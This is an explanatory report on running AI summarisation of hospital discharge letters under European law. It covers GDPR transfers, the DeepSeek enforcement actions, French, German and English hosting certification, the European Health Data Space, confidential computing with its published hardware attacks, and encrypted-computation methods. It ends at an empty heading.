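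A European-owned host has no American parent company, so American authorities would usually have to ask the authorities in the host's country for help. But a European company that does business abroad can receive orders there. In September 2025 a judge in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVH to give Canadian police customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. A European host may also rent its computers from an American cloud company, which then becomes a sub-processor subject to American orders.

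| Arrangement | Transfer under Chapter V? | Can an American order reach the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| US host, Frankfurt servers, engineers in the US can log in | Yes | Yes |
| EU subsidiary of a US host, Frankfurt servers, no access from outside the EU | No, unless the subsidiary passes the letter on | Possibly, through the parent |
| European-owned host on rented American cloud servers in Frankfurt | No, if nobody outside the EU has access | Possibly, through the cloud company |
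| European-owned host on its own servers in the EU | No | Usually only with help from European authorities |

For most hospitals, the second arrangement combined with zero retention leaves a fairly small risk that American criminal investigators will obtain patient data. A hospital that treats politicians or soldiers may reasonably want more protection. However, the European-owned host offers fewer models and may have a smaller security team. Moving a hospital's letters to a poorly defended host to avoid a rare court order would probably increase the danger to its patients.

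### The DeepSeek app

In 2025, European regulators took their firmest action over where chatbot data is sent, against the hosted app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored users' data in China, which has no EU adequacy decision. In January the Italian data protection authority asked the company what data it collected, why, and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after asking, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

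In May 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app in Germany, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it. She said DeepSeek had not shown convincingly that German users' data had protection equivalent to the EU's in China, where the authorities have far-reaching access to data held by Chinese companies.

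A technical objection to Kamp's position is that someone who types a question into a foreign app is not an exporter. The EDPB says this of people who give their own data directly to a company abroad. But Kamp also found that DeepSeek passed the data to processors in China, which can be a transfer by DeepSeek itself. A hospital cannot raise this objection if one of its doctors pastes the heart-failure letter into the app, because the hospital is then the exporter. It has neither an adequacy decision nor a signed set of clauses to rely on.

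South Korea's privacy regulator also found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. New downloads in South Korea stopped in February 2025 and resumed at the end of April, after DeepSeek changed its practices.

Data stored in Europe is still subject to the GDPR's transfer rules if staff in a third country can access it remotely. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that Chinese law protected the data to an equivalent standard. The same test applies to a hospital whose host keeps its letters in Frankfurt but has support engineers in a third country who can access them.

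None of these objections concerned the model itself. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its models, so a hospital can run one on its own machines or use it through a European host, and the letter then does not go to China. A hospital that uses a European host should assess it as it would for any other model, including who owns the host and whose servers it rents.

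## National rules for hosting health records

Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states keep or introduce further conditions, including limits, on the use of health, genetic and biometric data. A hospital may therefore be unable to use a host that meets the GDPR's own rules on contracts, security and transfers. A recital adds that these national conditions should not hamper the flow of data within the EU when they apply to cross-border processing, so a law that reserved patient records for domestic companies would be hard to defend.

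Doctors and the people who work with them have a duty of medical secrecy, separate from the GDPR, and breaking it is a crime in France and Germany. A processing contract under Article 28 satisfies the GDPR but does not release a doctor from this duty, so the hospital also needs a rule in national law that lets it share a patient's confidential information with a technology company.

### France's certificate for health-data hosts

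If the heart-failure patient was treated in Lyon, a company that hosts her records for the hospital needs a certificate as an *hébergeur de données de santé* (HDS), or health-data host, under Article L.1111-8 of the French Public Health Code. According to Privacy World's *V2.0 Certification of French Health Data Hosting Service Providers* (2026), this duty covers only data collected during prevention, diagnosis, care or social support, so a fitness company's step counts normally fall outside it. A hospital that keeps its own records on its own servers doesn't need a certificate. A company that hosts care records for others without one commits an offence punishable by up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine.

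The French digital health agency, the Agence du Numérique en Santé, writes the requirements for hosting health records, and the national accreditation committee approves the private firms that check them, according to G_NIUS's *Simplific'Action* (2026), an official guide for health start-ups. The requirements build on ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. One certificate, which the audit firm CYBEVAL (2026) issued in May, lasts three years with annual audits and is valid only while the holder also has an ISO 27001 certificate for the same scope. It lists the activities it covers, including running the platform for applications, administering the system that contains the health data, and making backups. This list matters to buyers because a company certified only for its buildings and machines has not been certified for the software it runs on them.

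Version 2.0 of the requirements obliges hosts to store health data in the European Economic Area and to tell customers about any access from outside it. Agence du Numérique en Santé's *Webinaire HDS* (2026) shows that 35% of certified hosts had moved to the new version by October 2025 and 64% by February 2026, three months before the old one expired. A decree of 24 March 2026 then wrote the storage rule and the related contract terms into the Public Health Code, with effect from September. The decree changed little for hosts already certified under version 2.0, because the agency had taken its terms from those requirements. The audit firm Schellman's *HDS Certification Is Evolving* (2026) announces a further revision, version 2.1, so the version number on a certificate is worth checking.

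Foreign-owned hosts can qualify for HDS certification. Google's cloud business obtained version 2.0 in September 2025, as thiebaut (2025) announced on the company's security forum. Certified hosts must also show customers which companies take part in the hosting and what access they have. The table in Red Hat's *Représentation des Garanties pour la Certification HDS* (2025) lists AWS as HDS-certified, but with access to health data possible from outside the EEA, from a country "as determined by the client". Clever Cloud, a French cloud company that competes with American providers, warns in *HDS et souveraineté* (2026) that the certificate alone does not remove the risk of access by foreign authorities. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the AWS entry supports it.

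### SecNumCloud and the national health-data platform

France has a stricter label, SecNumCloud, for buyers who want protection from foreign governments. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards it to individual cloud services. Since version 3.2, published in 2022, the provider must have its headquarters in the EU and must store and process the data there. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of the company, and non-EU shareholders together may not hold more than 39%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore cannot qualify directly, but they can license their technology to a company that does. The French defence group Thales controls one such company, S3NS, which runs Google's software and obtained the qualification in December 2025.

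Ordinary hospitals do not have to use a SecNumCloud service. The pressure to use one is on the state, and the longest dispute has been over its health research platform, formerly called the Health Data Hub. The platform gives researchers access to pseudonymised records. The government placed it on Microsoft's cloud, which already had an HDS certificate. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, refused to suspend the arrangement, though it accepted that American intelligence agencies might demand data from Microsoft. The health ministry promised to move the platform within about two years but did not. When the CNIL authorised a new research database on the platform in December 2023, it limited the authorisation to three years and regretted that no provider outside the reach of foreign law could meet the project's needs.

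A 2024 law on the digital space now requires state bodies, and this platform by name, to protect particularly sensitive data on commercial clouds against access by non-EU governments. In 2026 the state chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad, to replace Microsoft as the platform's host. The law let the platform stay with a certified American host for years, which is relevant to a hospital that only wants to summarise letters. A hospital building a large research archive can also see from this case how long a move takes once the archive depends on one company's tools.

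### What the French guide advises

The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), which sets quality standards for French care and certifies hospitals, and the CNIL have written a guide to AI in care. They consulted on a draft from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a note by the legal department of AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. They adopted the final version on 18 November (Frapin, *IA en santé*, 2026) and published it on 27 November.

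The final guide has eleven sheets, on topics from internal governance to ending a hospital's use of a system. According to Teston (2026) in *IA en santé*, it covers any AI system used in care, whether or not the system is a medical device, and creates no new obligations. Le Fil IA, a machine-written news service, counts 72 principles of good practice, 25 of them priorities (*La HAS et la CNIL publient un guide commun de onze fiches*, 2026). Only the legal duties that the guide restates carry penalties.

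The guide tells buyers to examine the supplier's contractual commitments on maintenance, security, access to useful information and what happens to the data. Small practices without the staff for this can rely on published studies, other users' experience or partnerships with larger institutions. The clearest advice on generative AI concerns tools that record a consultation and draft the notes. HAS and the CNIL do not ask for specific consent to every use of AI, but they recommend telling patients about voice recordings, video and photographs and obtaining their agreement. The Lyon hospital can therefore have her letter summarised without asking her, as long as it informs her, but should ask before a tool records her conversation with the cardiologist. The doctor also has to validate each decision made with the tool's help, according to Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations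 des cabinets médicaux*.

The draft covered the supply chain in more detail, and its advice remains useful although the final text has replaced it. In *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026) noted that more and more AI products depend on other companies' programming interfaces, and advised hospitals not to sign unless the supplier can clearly describe the whole path the data takes. They also wanted the contract to name the data the service does not need, such as the patient's identity and national health number, list the sub-processors and where they are established, and require the hospital's written agreement before a supplier reuses data for itself. They warned that a software update can add an AI feature to equipment the hospital already owns, without any purchase that would trigger a review.

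Renner and colleagues gave generative AI a separate chapter, mostly because staff were already using it without permission. The university hospital in Nancy counted 440,000 connections from its network to personal AI services in August 2025. One employee can generate many connections, and the count doesn't show how many patients' letters were sent. In an Ifop survey of 1,051 hospital workers that summer, cited by Le Fil IA, 32% said they used generative AI through their own tools and only 6% had received training. The draft recommended a list of approved uses, a written policy and, where necessary, filters that block dangerous sites. Filters work better if staff also have an approved tool, since the Monument Health case showed that clinicians can object strongly when a hospital removes a tool without replacing it.

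### Germany's cloud attestation and its criminal law

In Germany the main rule is section 393 of Social Code Book V, the law on statutory health insurance. It applies to hospitals, doctors and other providers in the statutory system, to statutory health and nursing-care insurers, and to processors working for any of them. They may process health data in a cloud service only if the company that processes it holds a current attestation under C5, a catalogue of security criteria published by the Federal Office for Information Security.

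An independent auditor writes the C5 report. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. Section 393 has required Type 2 since July 2025, though a 2025 ordinance lets companies rely on certain other certificates for a limited time while they work towards C5. The C5 report also lists what the customer has to do, such as managing its own user accounts, and section 393 requires the customer to do it. A German hospital that uses an attested host but lets departed staff keep their logins may therefore be breaking section 393.

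The company must have an establishment in Germany. It may process the data in Germany, elsewhere in the EU or the EEA, in Switzerland, or in a country covered by an adequacy decision. An American-owned host can meet these conditions, even with servers in the United States, as long as the Data Privacy Framework remains valid. But section 393 refers to adequacy decisions and not to standard contractual clauses. If the Court of Justice annulled the American decision, the Munich hospital could not rely on the clauses instead, as a hospital in Vienna might, and would have to insist on processing in Europe from that day.

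Under section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code, a doctor who discloses a patient's secrets without authority faces up to a year in prison or a fine. Until a reform in 2017, it was doubtful whether a doctor could let an outside computer company see patient data without the patient's consent. The section now allows disclosure to people who assist in the doctor's work, as far as using their services requires it. A doctor who fails to ensure that these people are bound to secrecy commits an offence if one of them reveals a secret. Service providers who reveal secrets also commit an offence, and they must ensure that any subcontractors are bound to secrecy.

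The Munich hospital therefore needs a secrecy undertaking from the host, either in the processing contract or in a separate agreement, and it must cover sub-processors. The words "to the extent" also bear on what goes into the prompt. The host hardly needs the patient's name to write a summary, so removing it also supports the hospital's position under criminal law. State hospital laws can add conditions. Bavaria's, for example, largely kept medical records inside hospitals until it was amended in 2022.

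### England's guidance on transcription tools

England has no compulsory certificate for companies that host health records. Data protection law there still closely follows the GDPR, and doctors owe a duty of confidence under the common law. The NHS controls its suppliers mainly through standards and purchasing. Companies with access to NHS patient data complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, an annual self-assessment.

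NHS England's guidance on AI-enabled ambient scribing, published in April 2025, covers tools that listen to a consultation and draft the record. The hospital or practice must carry out a data protection impact assessment and a clinical safety assessment, and the supplier must have done its own safety work. Under the guidance, software that summarises with generative AI, rather than only transcribing, is likely to count as a medical device, in which case it must be registered with the medicines and devices regulator. Renner and colleagues cite Britain as a country where the rules have shifted in this way, and note that in France most generative tools used in care are not yet classed as medical devices. The same discharge-letter summariser could therefore need registration in Britain but not in France.

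In June 2025 NHS England warned hospitals and practices that some of them were using tools that did not meet these standards. In January 2026 it published a register of suppliers that certify their own compliance. Buyers can use the register to narrow their options, but it does not replace their own checks. Foreign ownership does not disqualify a supplier, and the NHS runs its own email on Microsoft's cloud.

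### What the European Health Data Space will add

Regulation 2025/327 creates the European Health Data Space, a common EU system for sharing health records. It entered into force in March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027. Patient summaries and electronic prescriptions must be exchangeable across borders from March 2029, and discharge reports, laboratory results and medical images from March 2031. Most of the rules on reusing records for research, policy and product development apply from March 2029.

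The regulation does not prescribe where hospitals store records used for care. Article 86 leaves countries free to require storage within the EU, which confirms the freedom France has used without requiring other countries to do the same.

The rules for reusing records are stricter. A researcher or company that wants records for an approved purpose, which can include training an AI system, must get a permit from a public body and then work inside a secure processing environment. This is a controlled computer system where authorised users can analyse the data, but their activity is logged and they can take out only results that identify nobody. The public bodies and these environments must keep personal data in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. A developer could one day train a model on thousands of Lyon discharge letters this way, but would have to show that the model contained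 no personal data before taking it out. Regulators apply the same difficult test to any claim that a model is anonymous.

These rules on reuse don't apply to summarizing one patient's letter for that patient's care. A hospital therefore doesn't need a secure processing environment under the regulation to use a hosted model on the ward.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the check covers | Does it cover running the model? | Can a foreign-owned host qualify? |
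|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, HDS | Companies that host care records for others | Security management for named hosting activities | Yes if the model service stores letters; unsettled if it does not | Yes, as Google and AWS have |
| France, SecNumCloud | Mainly state bodies with very sensitive data | A particular cloud service, and who owns its provider | Yes, if the model belongs to the qualified service | Only with small non-EU shareholdings |
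| Germany, section 393 | Providers and insurers in the statutory system, and their processors | Controls that an auditor has tested over time | Yes, because it applies to processing | Yes, with an establishment in Germany |
| England, NHS standards | NHS bodies and their suppliers | The supplier's security and clinical safety, partly by self-assessment | Yes, through the hospital's own assessments | Yes |

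### When a certified host calls an uncertified model

Suppose the Lyon hospital's record system runs on a host with a current HDS certificate, and the system's brochure carries the HDS logo. When a doctor presses the "summarise" button, the system sends the discharge letter to a model service run by another company, which has no HDS certificate, and displays the reply.

The certificate covers only the first company's listed activities. Whether the second company needs its own depends on whether it hosts the letter. If it keeps prompts in an abuse log for 30 days, it is storing care data on the hospital's behalf, and the case for requiring a certificate is strong. Under zero data retention the answer is less clear. The Public Health Code exempts companies that receive data for a short period to type it in, format it, print it or digitise it, which fits a scanning bureau. The model service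 could argue that a few seconds of summarising is just as brief and leaves even less data behind. But a summary creates new medical text, which is more than formatting, and G_NIUS describes certification as compulsory "as soon as this data is outsourced".

Until a court or the agency settles the point, the hospital should insist on a certified model service, because hosting without a certificate is a crime and a mistake would put patients' letters at risk. The host's table of guarantees may not reveal an uncertified service. It lists the companies that take part in hosting, and a host that regards the summarise button as an ordinary software feature might leave the model service out. The draft guide's request for the full path of the data, including outside programming interfaces, is a better way to find it.

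German law is clearer here because section 393 covers cloud processing as well as storage. The model service in Munich needs its own attestation or must be covered by the host's. An auditor may leave subcontractors out of a C5 report, provided the report discloses this, so the hospital has to read the description of the audited system as well as the auditor's opinion. Section 203 also applies to the call and requires the host to bind the model company to secrecy.

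### How much a certificate is worth

The best argument for certification is that a hospital can check it before buying. General practices and most hospitals cannot inspect a data centre, but they can look up a certificate's dates, version and covered activities in a few minutes. One audit also serves thousands of customers who would otherwise each send the host the same questionnaire. Audits recur, so a host that lets its security decline risks losing its certificate and, with it, its French health customers. Under the GDPR alone, a hospital must judge for itself whether a host offers "sufficient guarantees", and it may discover a mistake only after a breach.

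However, audits cost money, which small hosts may not have and large hosts recover from their customers. Audits are also slow. A Type 2 report covers months that have already passed, so it cannot include a model service launched last month, and developers replace their leading models several times a year. A hospital that buys only audited services will therefore often use an older model. One that insists on SecNumCloud will have even fewer models to choose from, because the companies with the strongest closed models offer them mainly through American clouds. An older model can summarise letters, so the loss there is small, but it would matter more for a tool meant to catch a rare diagnosis.

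The more serious objection is that an audit examines how a company manages security and does not prove that nobody can read the patient's letter. Agence du Numérique en Santé's *Certification HDS* (2026) describes several of the requirements that HDS adds to ISO 27001. Three require the host to state in its security management system that it hosts health data, and another requires it to include certain listed risks in its risk analysis. These requirements are sensible, but a host can meet all of them while its administrators are still technically able to open the letter, provided it has procedures to stop them from doing so improperly.

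A defender of certification can reply that procedures prevent most real harm, and the breach at the Loire hospital, which lacked basic access controls, supports that view. A certificate is therefore a good way to screen hosts. It is weaker as proof after a breach, because the Lyon hospital would also have to account for its own choices, such as which staff could press the button, which its host's certificate does not cover.

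## Encrypting data while the model is using it

A certified host can promise that its administrators won't open a patient's letter, but the letter is still readable in the machine's memory while the model works on it. Confidential computing is meant to keep the letter in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. A more radical method has the host compute on text that stays encrypted throughout. Confidential computing already runs large models at close to normal speed, while computing on encrypted text takes hours to produce a short summary.

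### The letter inside isolated memory

Engineers call the isolated area a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the area's memory and blocks access by all other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, which divides one physical server into several virtual ones. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia has extended the protection to its recent GPUs, the chips that run the model.

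To send the heart-failure letter to such a service, the hospital's software would first request the environment's public key. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the matching private key, which only the isolated environment should hold.

An attestation comes with the public key. When the environment starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software loaded into the environment. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU also produces a signed report, and it releases the keys for its link to the processor only after the attestation checks succeed, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

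If the reports pass, the hospital's software encrypts the letter and sends it. A relay company such as Cloudflare may remove the outer TLS layer, but it sees only the encrypted letter inside. The processor decrypts the letter in isolated memory and passes it to the GPU over an encrypted link. If the host spreads the model over several GPUs, the hardware encrypts the traffic between them too. The model works on unencrypted data, and the environment encrypts the summary so that only the hospital's software can open it.

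The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) studied a design in which the trusted execution environment shuts down and erases its contents when the work is done or a check fails (*Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles*, 2026).

### What the hospital must check, and whom it still trusts

| Check before sending | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The signature on the report traces back to the chip maker | An ordinary server poses as an isolated one |
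| The fingerprint matches a software version the hospital accepts | Altered software copies the letters |
| The public key belongs to the environment that produced the report | The hospital encrypts the letter for someone else's machine |
| The firmware is current and debugging is off | An attacker uses a known flaw or reads the memory through the debugging function |

A hospital that makes all these checks still has to trust the chip maker, because every other check depends on the maker's key. It also has to trust the software. The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it behaves well, so a program that writes every letter to an outside log would pass attestation if the hospital had accepted that version. Careful hosts therefore publish the software image, ideally with the source code and instructions for rebuilding it, so that outsiders can confirm the fingerprint. Even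 when the isolation works as designed, a reviewer can read a letter about an overdose if the attested software exports letters flagged by abuse screening for human review.

Some services use a separate key service that releases the private key to any environment that passes attestation. A host that runs the key service and can change its rules could release the key to any machine it chooses. IMY gave great weight to the customer's control of both the attestation checks and the keys in its case, and considered control by an independent third party a good alternative. For clinical AI, Dhiman similarly recommends that the client verify the attestation before sending PHI and that only attested environments receive keys.

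Every software update changes the fingerprint, so the hospital, or someone it trusts, also has to approve each new version. A hospital that accepts whatever the host publishes loses most of the benefit of these checks.

Some customers cannot make these checks. The German data protection authorities warn in *Confidential Cloud Computing* (DSK, 2025) that an application usually needs special programming to pass the attestation on to its users. They also found suppliers using the term "confidential computing" for products that only restrict access, so the label is weak evidence that a product encrypts data while processing it.

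### Services on offer

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that an iPhone or Mac cannot process itself. According to Apple's 2024 description, it runs on Apple's own server chips, keeps no user data after replying, and gives staff no privileged access to a running server. Apple records the software image of every production server in a public log, and a device will not send data to a server whose software is missing from the log. Apple gave auditors and researchers early access and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Users still rely on Apple for the device, the server chips and the software, but outsiders can inspect the software it runs.

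Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for phone features. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found problems in the attestation and a timing weakness that might unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the timing weakness as low risk. Meta's Private Processing, which NCC Group also reviewed, summarises unread WhatsApp messages on AMD and Nvidia hardware.

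These systems were built for consumers, so a doctor who used one for a patient's letter would again be using a private account. A hospital can instead rent a virtual machine with a confidential GPU from Google Cloud or Microsoft, install an open-weight model on it, and write or buy the software that checks the attestation. The German company Edgeless Systems sells a more complete service, Privatemode, which hosts open-weight models and supplies software that checks the attestation before sending a prompt. In 2024 Microsoft previewed a confidential version of its hosted speech recognition, with a key service of the kind described above.

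### How much speed it costs

Isolation adds almost no time to the model's arithmetic. The delay comes from the encrypted links between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid showed this with a small test program that sent the GPU about 181 commands for each step of text generation. A step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. When the program recorded all the commands and sent them as one, a step took 2.5 milliseconds normally and 2.6 in confidential mode.

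This explains why published measurements differ so much.

| Measurement | Hardware and models | Loss of throughput in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100; models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15.0% and 17.5% |
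| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, the newer generation; models up to 397 billion parameters | 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% with standard settings |
| Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | One H100 that keeps swapping models in and out | About 31–41% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Mozilla's Anonym, report larger losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they measure the gap against the slower, confidential run. They also found that the wait for the first word grew by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from a low figure, but the mechanism they propose is convincing because it also explains the high figures. The same mechanism makes swapping models slow, because the machine has to encrypt and decrypt the entire model each time it loads one.

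The delay hardly matters for the discharge letter. If the summary normally starts after half a second, a 28% delay adds about a seventh of a second. The extra hardware can matter more. To serve the same traffic, a host needs about 1–3% more GPUs if it tunes them well, but roughly 43–67% more if standard settings reduce its throughput by 30–40%. A hospital with no GPU budget can also run a smaller model on ordinary processors. Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 10% on these for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, though ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs to begin with.

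### Attacks on isolated memory

Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection in the laboratory. The access these attacks required matters most to a hospital, because a hosting provider has kinds of access that an outside thief lacks.

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | A device fitted between the processor and its memory | Theft of secret keys on Intel and AMD machines, including keys that sign attestations | Both makers call such attacks out of scope |
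| StackWarp, January 2026 | Privileged control of the host server | An attacker's code runs inside a protected AMD machine | AMD tracks it as a registered vulnerability |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | The processor reads outdated memory as if it were current; forged attestations on Intel TDX | The researchers coordinated disclosure with both makers |
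| Mior and Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and, for Mior, the start-up firmware as well | Theft of data from protected AMD machines; Mior can also fake attestations | AMD issued some fixes in August, with more to follow |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a reply to the attack of the same name, maintains the company's position that it does not aim to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can also undermine attestation on Nvidia's GPUs and let someone run AI workloads without any isolation.

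*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and an earlier physical attack to the same weakness. The hardware encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can learn from repetitions. Only a redesigned processor can fix this weakness. The attack described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) works because the processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. The device used in the DDRop attack costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

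The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who fears outsiders, because it is hard to fit a device inside a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring for a hospital that wants protection from the host, which owns the building and employs the technicians. Mior and Skyfall are more worrying still because they need no physical access. A cloud company's administrators control the hypervisor, and The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes attacks by such a host. The hospital's best defence is to refuse any machine whose attestation shows outdated firmware, though a host that can forge the attestation report could hide that too.

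Attackers may also target the connection instead of the chip. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection, so that the hospital verifies a genuine server but encrypts the letter for a compromised one. The attestation proves which software is running but doesn't identify the machine at the other end. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to that machine, and none prevented the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing and Contrast, another Edgeless Systems product.

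Even so, isolation makes misuse by a host much harder. An administrator with full control of the machine could otherwise copy a letter from memory using ordinary tools. Isolation means they have to exploit a specialised flaw before the maker patches it, or tamper with the hardware. Both are difficult for one employee to do unnoticed, but easier for a host acting as an organisation, for instance under a government order.

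### Calculating on text that stays encrypted

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital does not have to trust the host's chips to keep the letter private. The host computes directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result, and only the hospital holds the key.

As a toy example, suppose the patient takes 40 mg of a diuretic in the morning and 20 mg in the evening, and the hospital wants the host to add the doses without learning them. All sums wrap around at 1,000, as hours on a clock do at 12.

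1. The hospital picks two secret random numbers, 731 and 458.
2. It adds one to each dose. 40 + 731 = 771, and 20 + 458 = 478. It sends 771 and 478.
3. The host adds them. 771 + 478 = 1,249, which wraps around to 249. It returns 249.
4. The hospital subtracts its secret numbers, which add up to 1,189, or 189 after wrapping. 249 − 189 = 60.

The total is 60 mg, and the host has seen only random-looking numbers. Real schemes use one key for many numbers and let the host multiply as well as add, because a language model needs both. Multiplication causes most of the slowdown. An encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the host has to refresh it in a slow operation called bootstrapping. In Kanpak and Unat's *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), one refresh takes about 0.37 seconds on an H100 GPU, and producing a single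 token takes 1,072 refreshes.

Secure multiparty computation divides trust between several organisations. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes splitting each number into random shares that add up to it. The hospital gives each company one share. Using the same clock, 40 becomes 731 and 309, and 20 becomes 458 and 562. The first company adds its shares and gets 189, the second gets 871, and together these make 1,060, which is 60 on the clock. Neither company learns a dose unless the two pool their shares, so the hospital needs independent hosts. Multiplication again makes the method slow, because the companies have to exchange messages throughout.

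| System | Model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, homomorphic | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Under 100 seconds per token |
| *ROSETTA* (2026), homomorphic | GPT-2 Base to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token |
| Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, homomorphic | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 366 seconds for one pass over a 128-token input |
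| Kanpak and Unat, homomorphic, with the customer offline | GPT-2 small, about 0.1 billion parameters | 544 seconds per token, after 4,630 seconds for the prompt |
| PUMA, multiparty with three parties, as reported in *From Models to Services* (2026) | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token |
| BumbleBee, multiparty with two parties, as reported in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | About 8 minutes per token |

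The times are not directly comparable, because the systems use different hardware and prompt lengths and some leave out the time spent reading the prompt. Even so, these systems are too slow for practical use. At 100 seconds per token, a five-sentence summary of roughly 150 tokens takes more than four hours. A hospital that sent 20,000 letters a year would need nearly ten GPUs running continuously, and the model would be far weaker than the ones it can rent today.

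The methods are improving quickly. Fan and colleagues ran the same model on the same hardware about 4.5 times faster than an earlier design. A further hundredfold gain would bring the summary down to two and a half minutes, which would suit overnight processing. But a hospital can't adopt these methods alone, because the host has to run the protocol. Most of these systems also assume that the host follows the protocol, so they keep a curious host from reading the letter but don't stop a malicious one from returning a summary with the wrong dose.

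### Whether a host that cannot read the letter is still a processor

A US hospital would almost certainly need a BAA even if the host used isolated memory or homomorphic encryption. This is an inference from HHS's rule on cloud companies that store encrypted files without the key. Dhiman links isolated memory to the Security Rule's requirements on access control, integrity and transmission security, but that is one engineer's reading, not an official one.

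In Europe, IMY has given a more detailed answer. It examined Volvo's plan to send video from its trucks to isolated environments run by a mobile network operator. The video may show other road users, so it can contain personal data. IMY considered that the provider of such an environment would typically be a processor in commercial services, but several facts weighed against that conclusion in Volvo's project. Volvo alone controlled the attestation checks and the keys. The operator had no technical way to see the video, had nothing left to return or delete afterwards, and could hardly have helped Volvo answer people's requests about their data.

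IMY compared examples of service providers in the EDPB's guidelines. A company that hosts encrypted files is a processor, but an office-cleaning firm is not, even though its staff might glimpse a document. One objection is that an operator whose machines carry out the calculation does much more with the data than a cleaner does. IMY left room for that objection by writing that the facts "may weigh against" processor status.

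The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Sweden's Data Protection Authority Issues Landmark GDPR Guidance on Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) calls IMY's report the first European regulatory assessment based on a real operational scenario. However, the consortium promotes confidential computing, and Volvo's service was not yet running when IMY assessed it.

The usual hosting arrangement fails most of IMY's tests. The host chooses the model, writes the software image, often runs the key service and provides support, so it remains a processor. A hospital that rents a confidential machine, installs its own model and controls the attestation and keys comes closer to Volvo's position. The hospital should probably still sign a processing contract, because not having one breaches Article 28 if a regulator disagrees with its analysis, and an unnecessary contract does little harm.

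### Whether the letter is still transferred

If the host is a processor in Virginia, sending it the letter is a transfer even if it cannot read the letter, because the EDPB's test depends on where the importer is. IMY's reasoning might support an argument that a host with no role under the GDPR cannot be an importer, but IMY did not address transfers, and a hospital would take a considerable risk by relying on that argument.

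Confidential computing may still help the hospital meet the transfer rules. In *Confidential computing*, an article for the EDPS, Attoresi expects the technology to make compliance easier when the servers are in a country without an adequacy decision, and lists health data among the cases where it could prevent cloud providers from gaining access. The DSK is more sceptical. It sees high value in the technology if nobody physically attacks the hardware, but little if the operator has to give a third party access to the machines or hand over keys. A foreign intelligence order could require the operator to do either.

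The DSK's caution has held up better, since the attacks of 2026 gave a rogue host ways in that the makers had not foreseen. If a government ordered the host to change the software, the fingerprint would change, and a hospital that checks it would notice. But if the government ordered a hardware attack, the attestation might show no trace of it. The EDPB's 2021 transfer recommendations do not list isolated memory among the effective measures, so a hospital that needed such a measure to send letters to an unsafe country could not safely rely on it. Homomorphic encryption would fit those recommendations much better, because the host never needs readable text, but it is too slow to use.

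### What authorities have accepted

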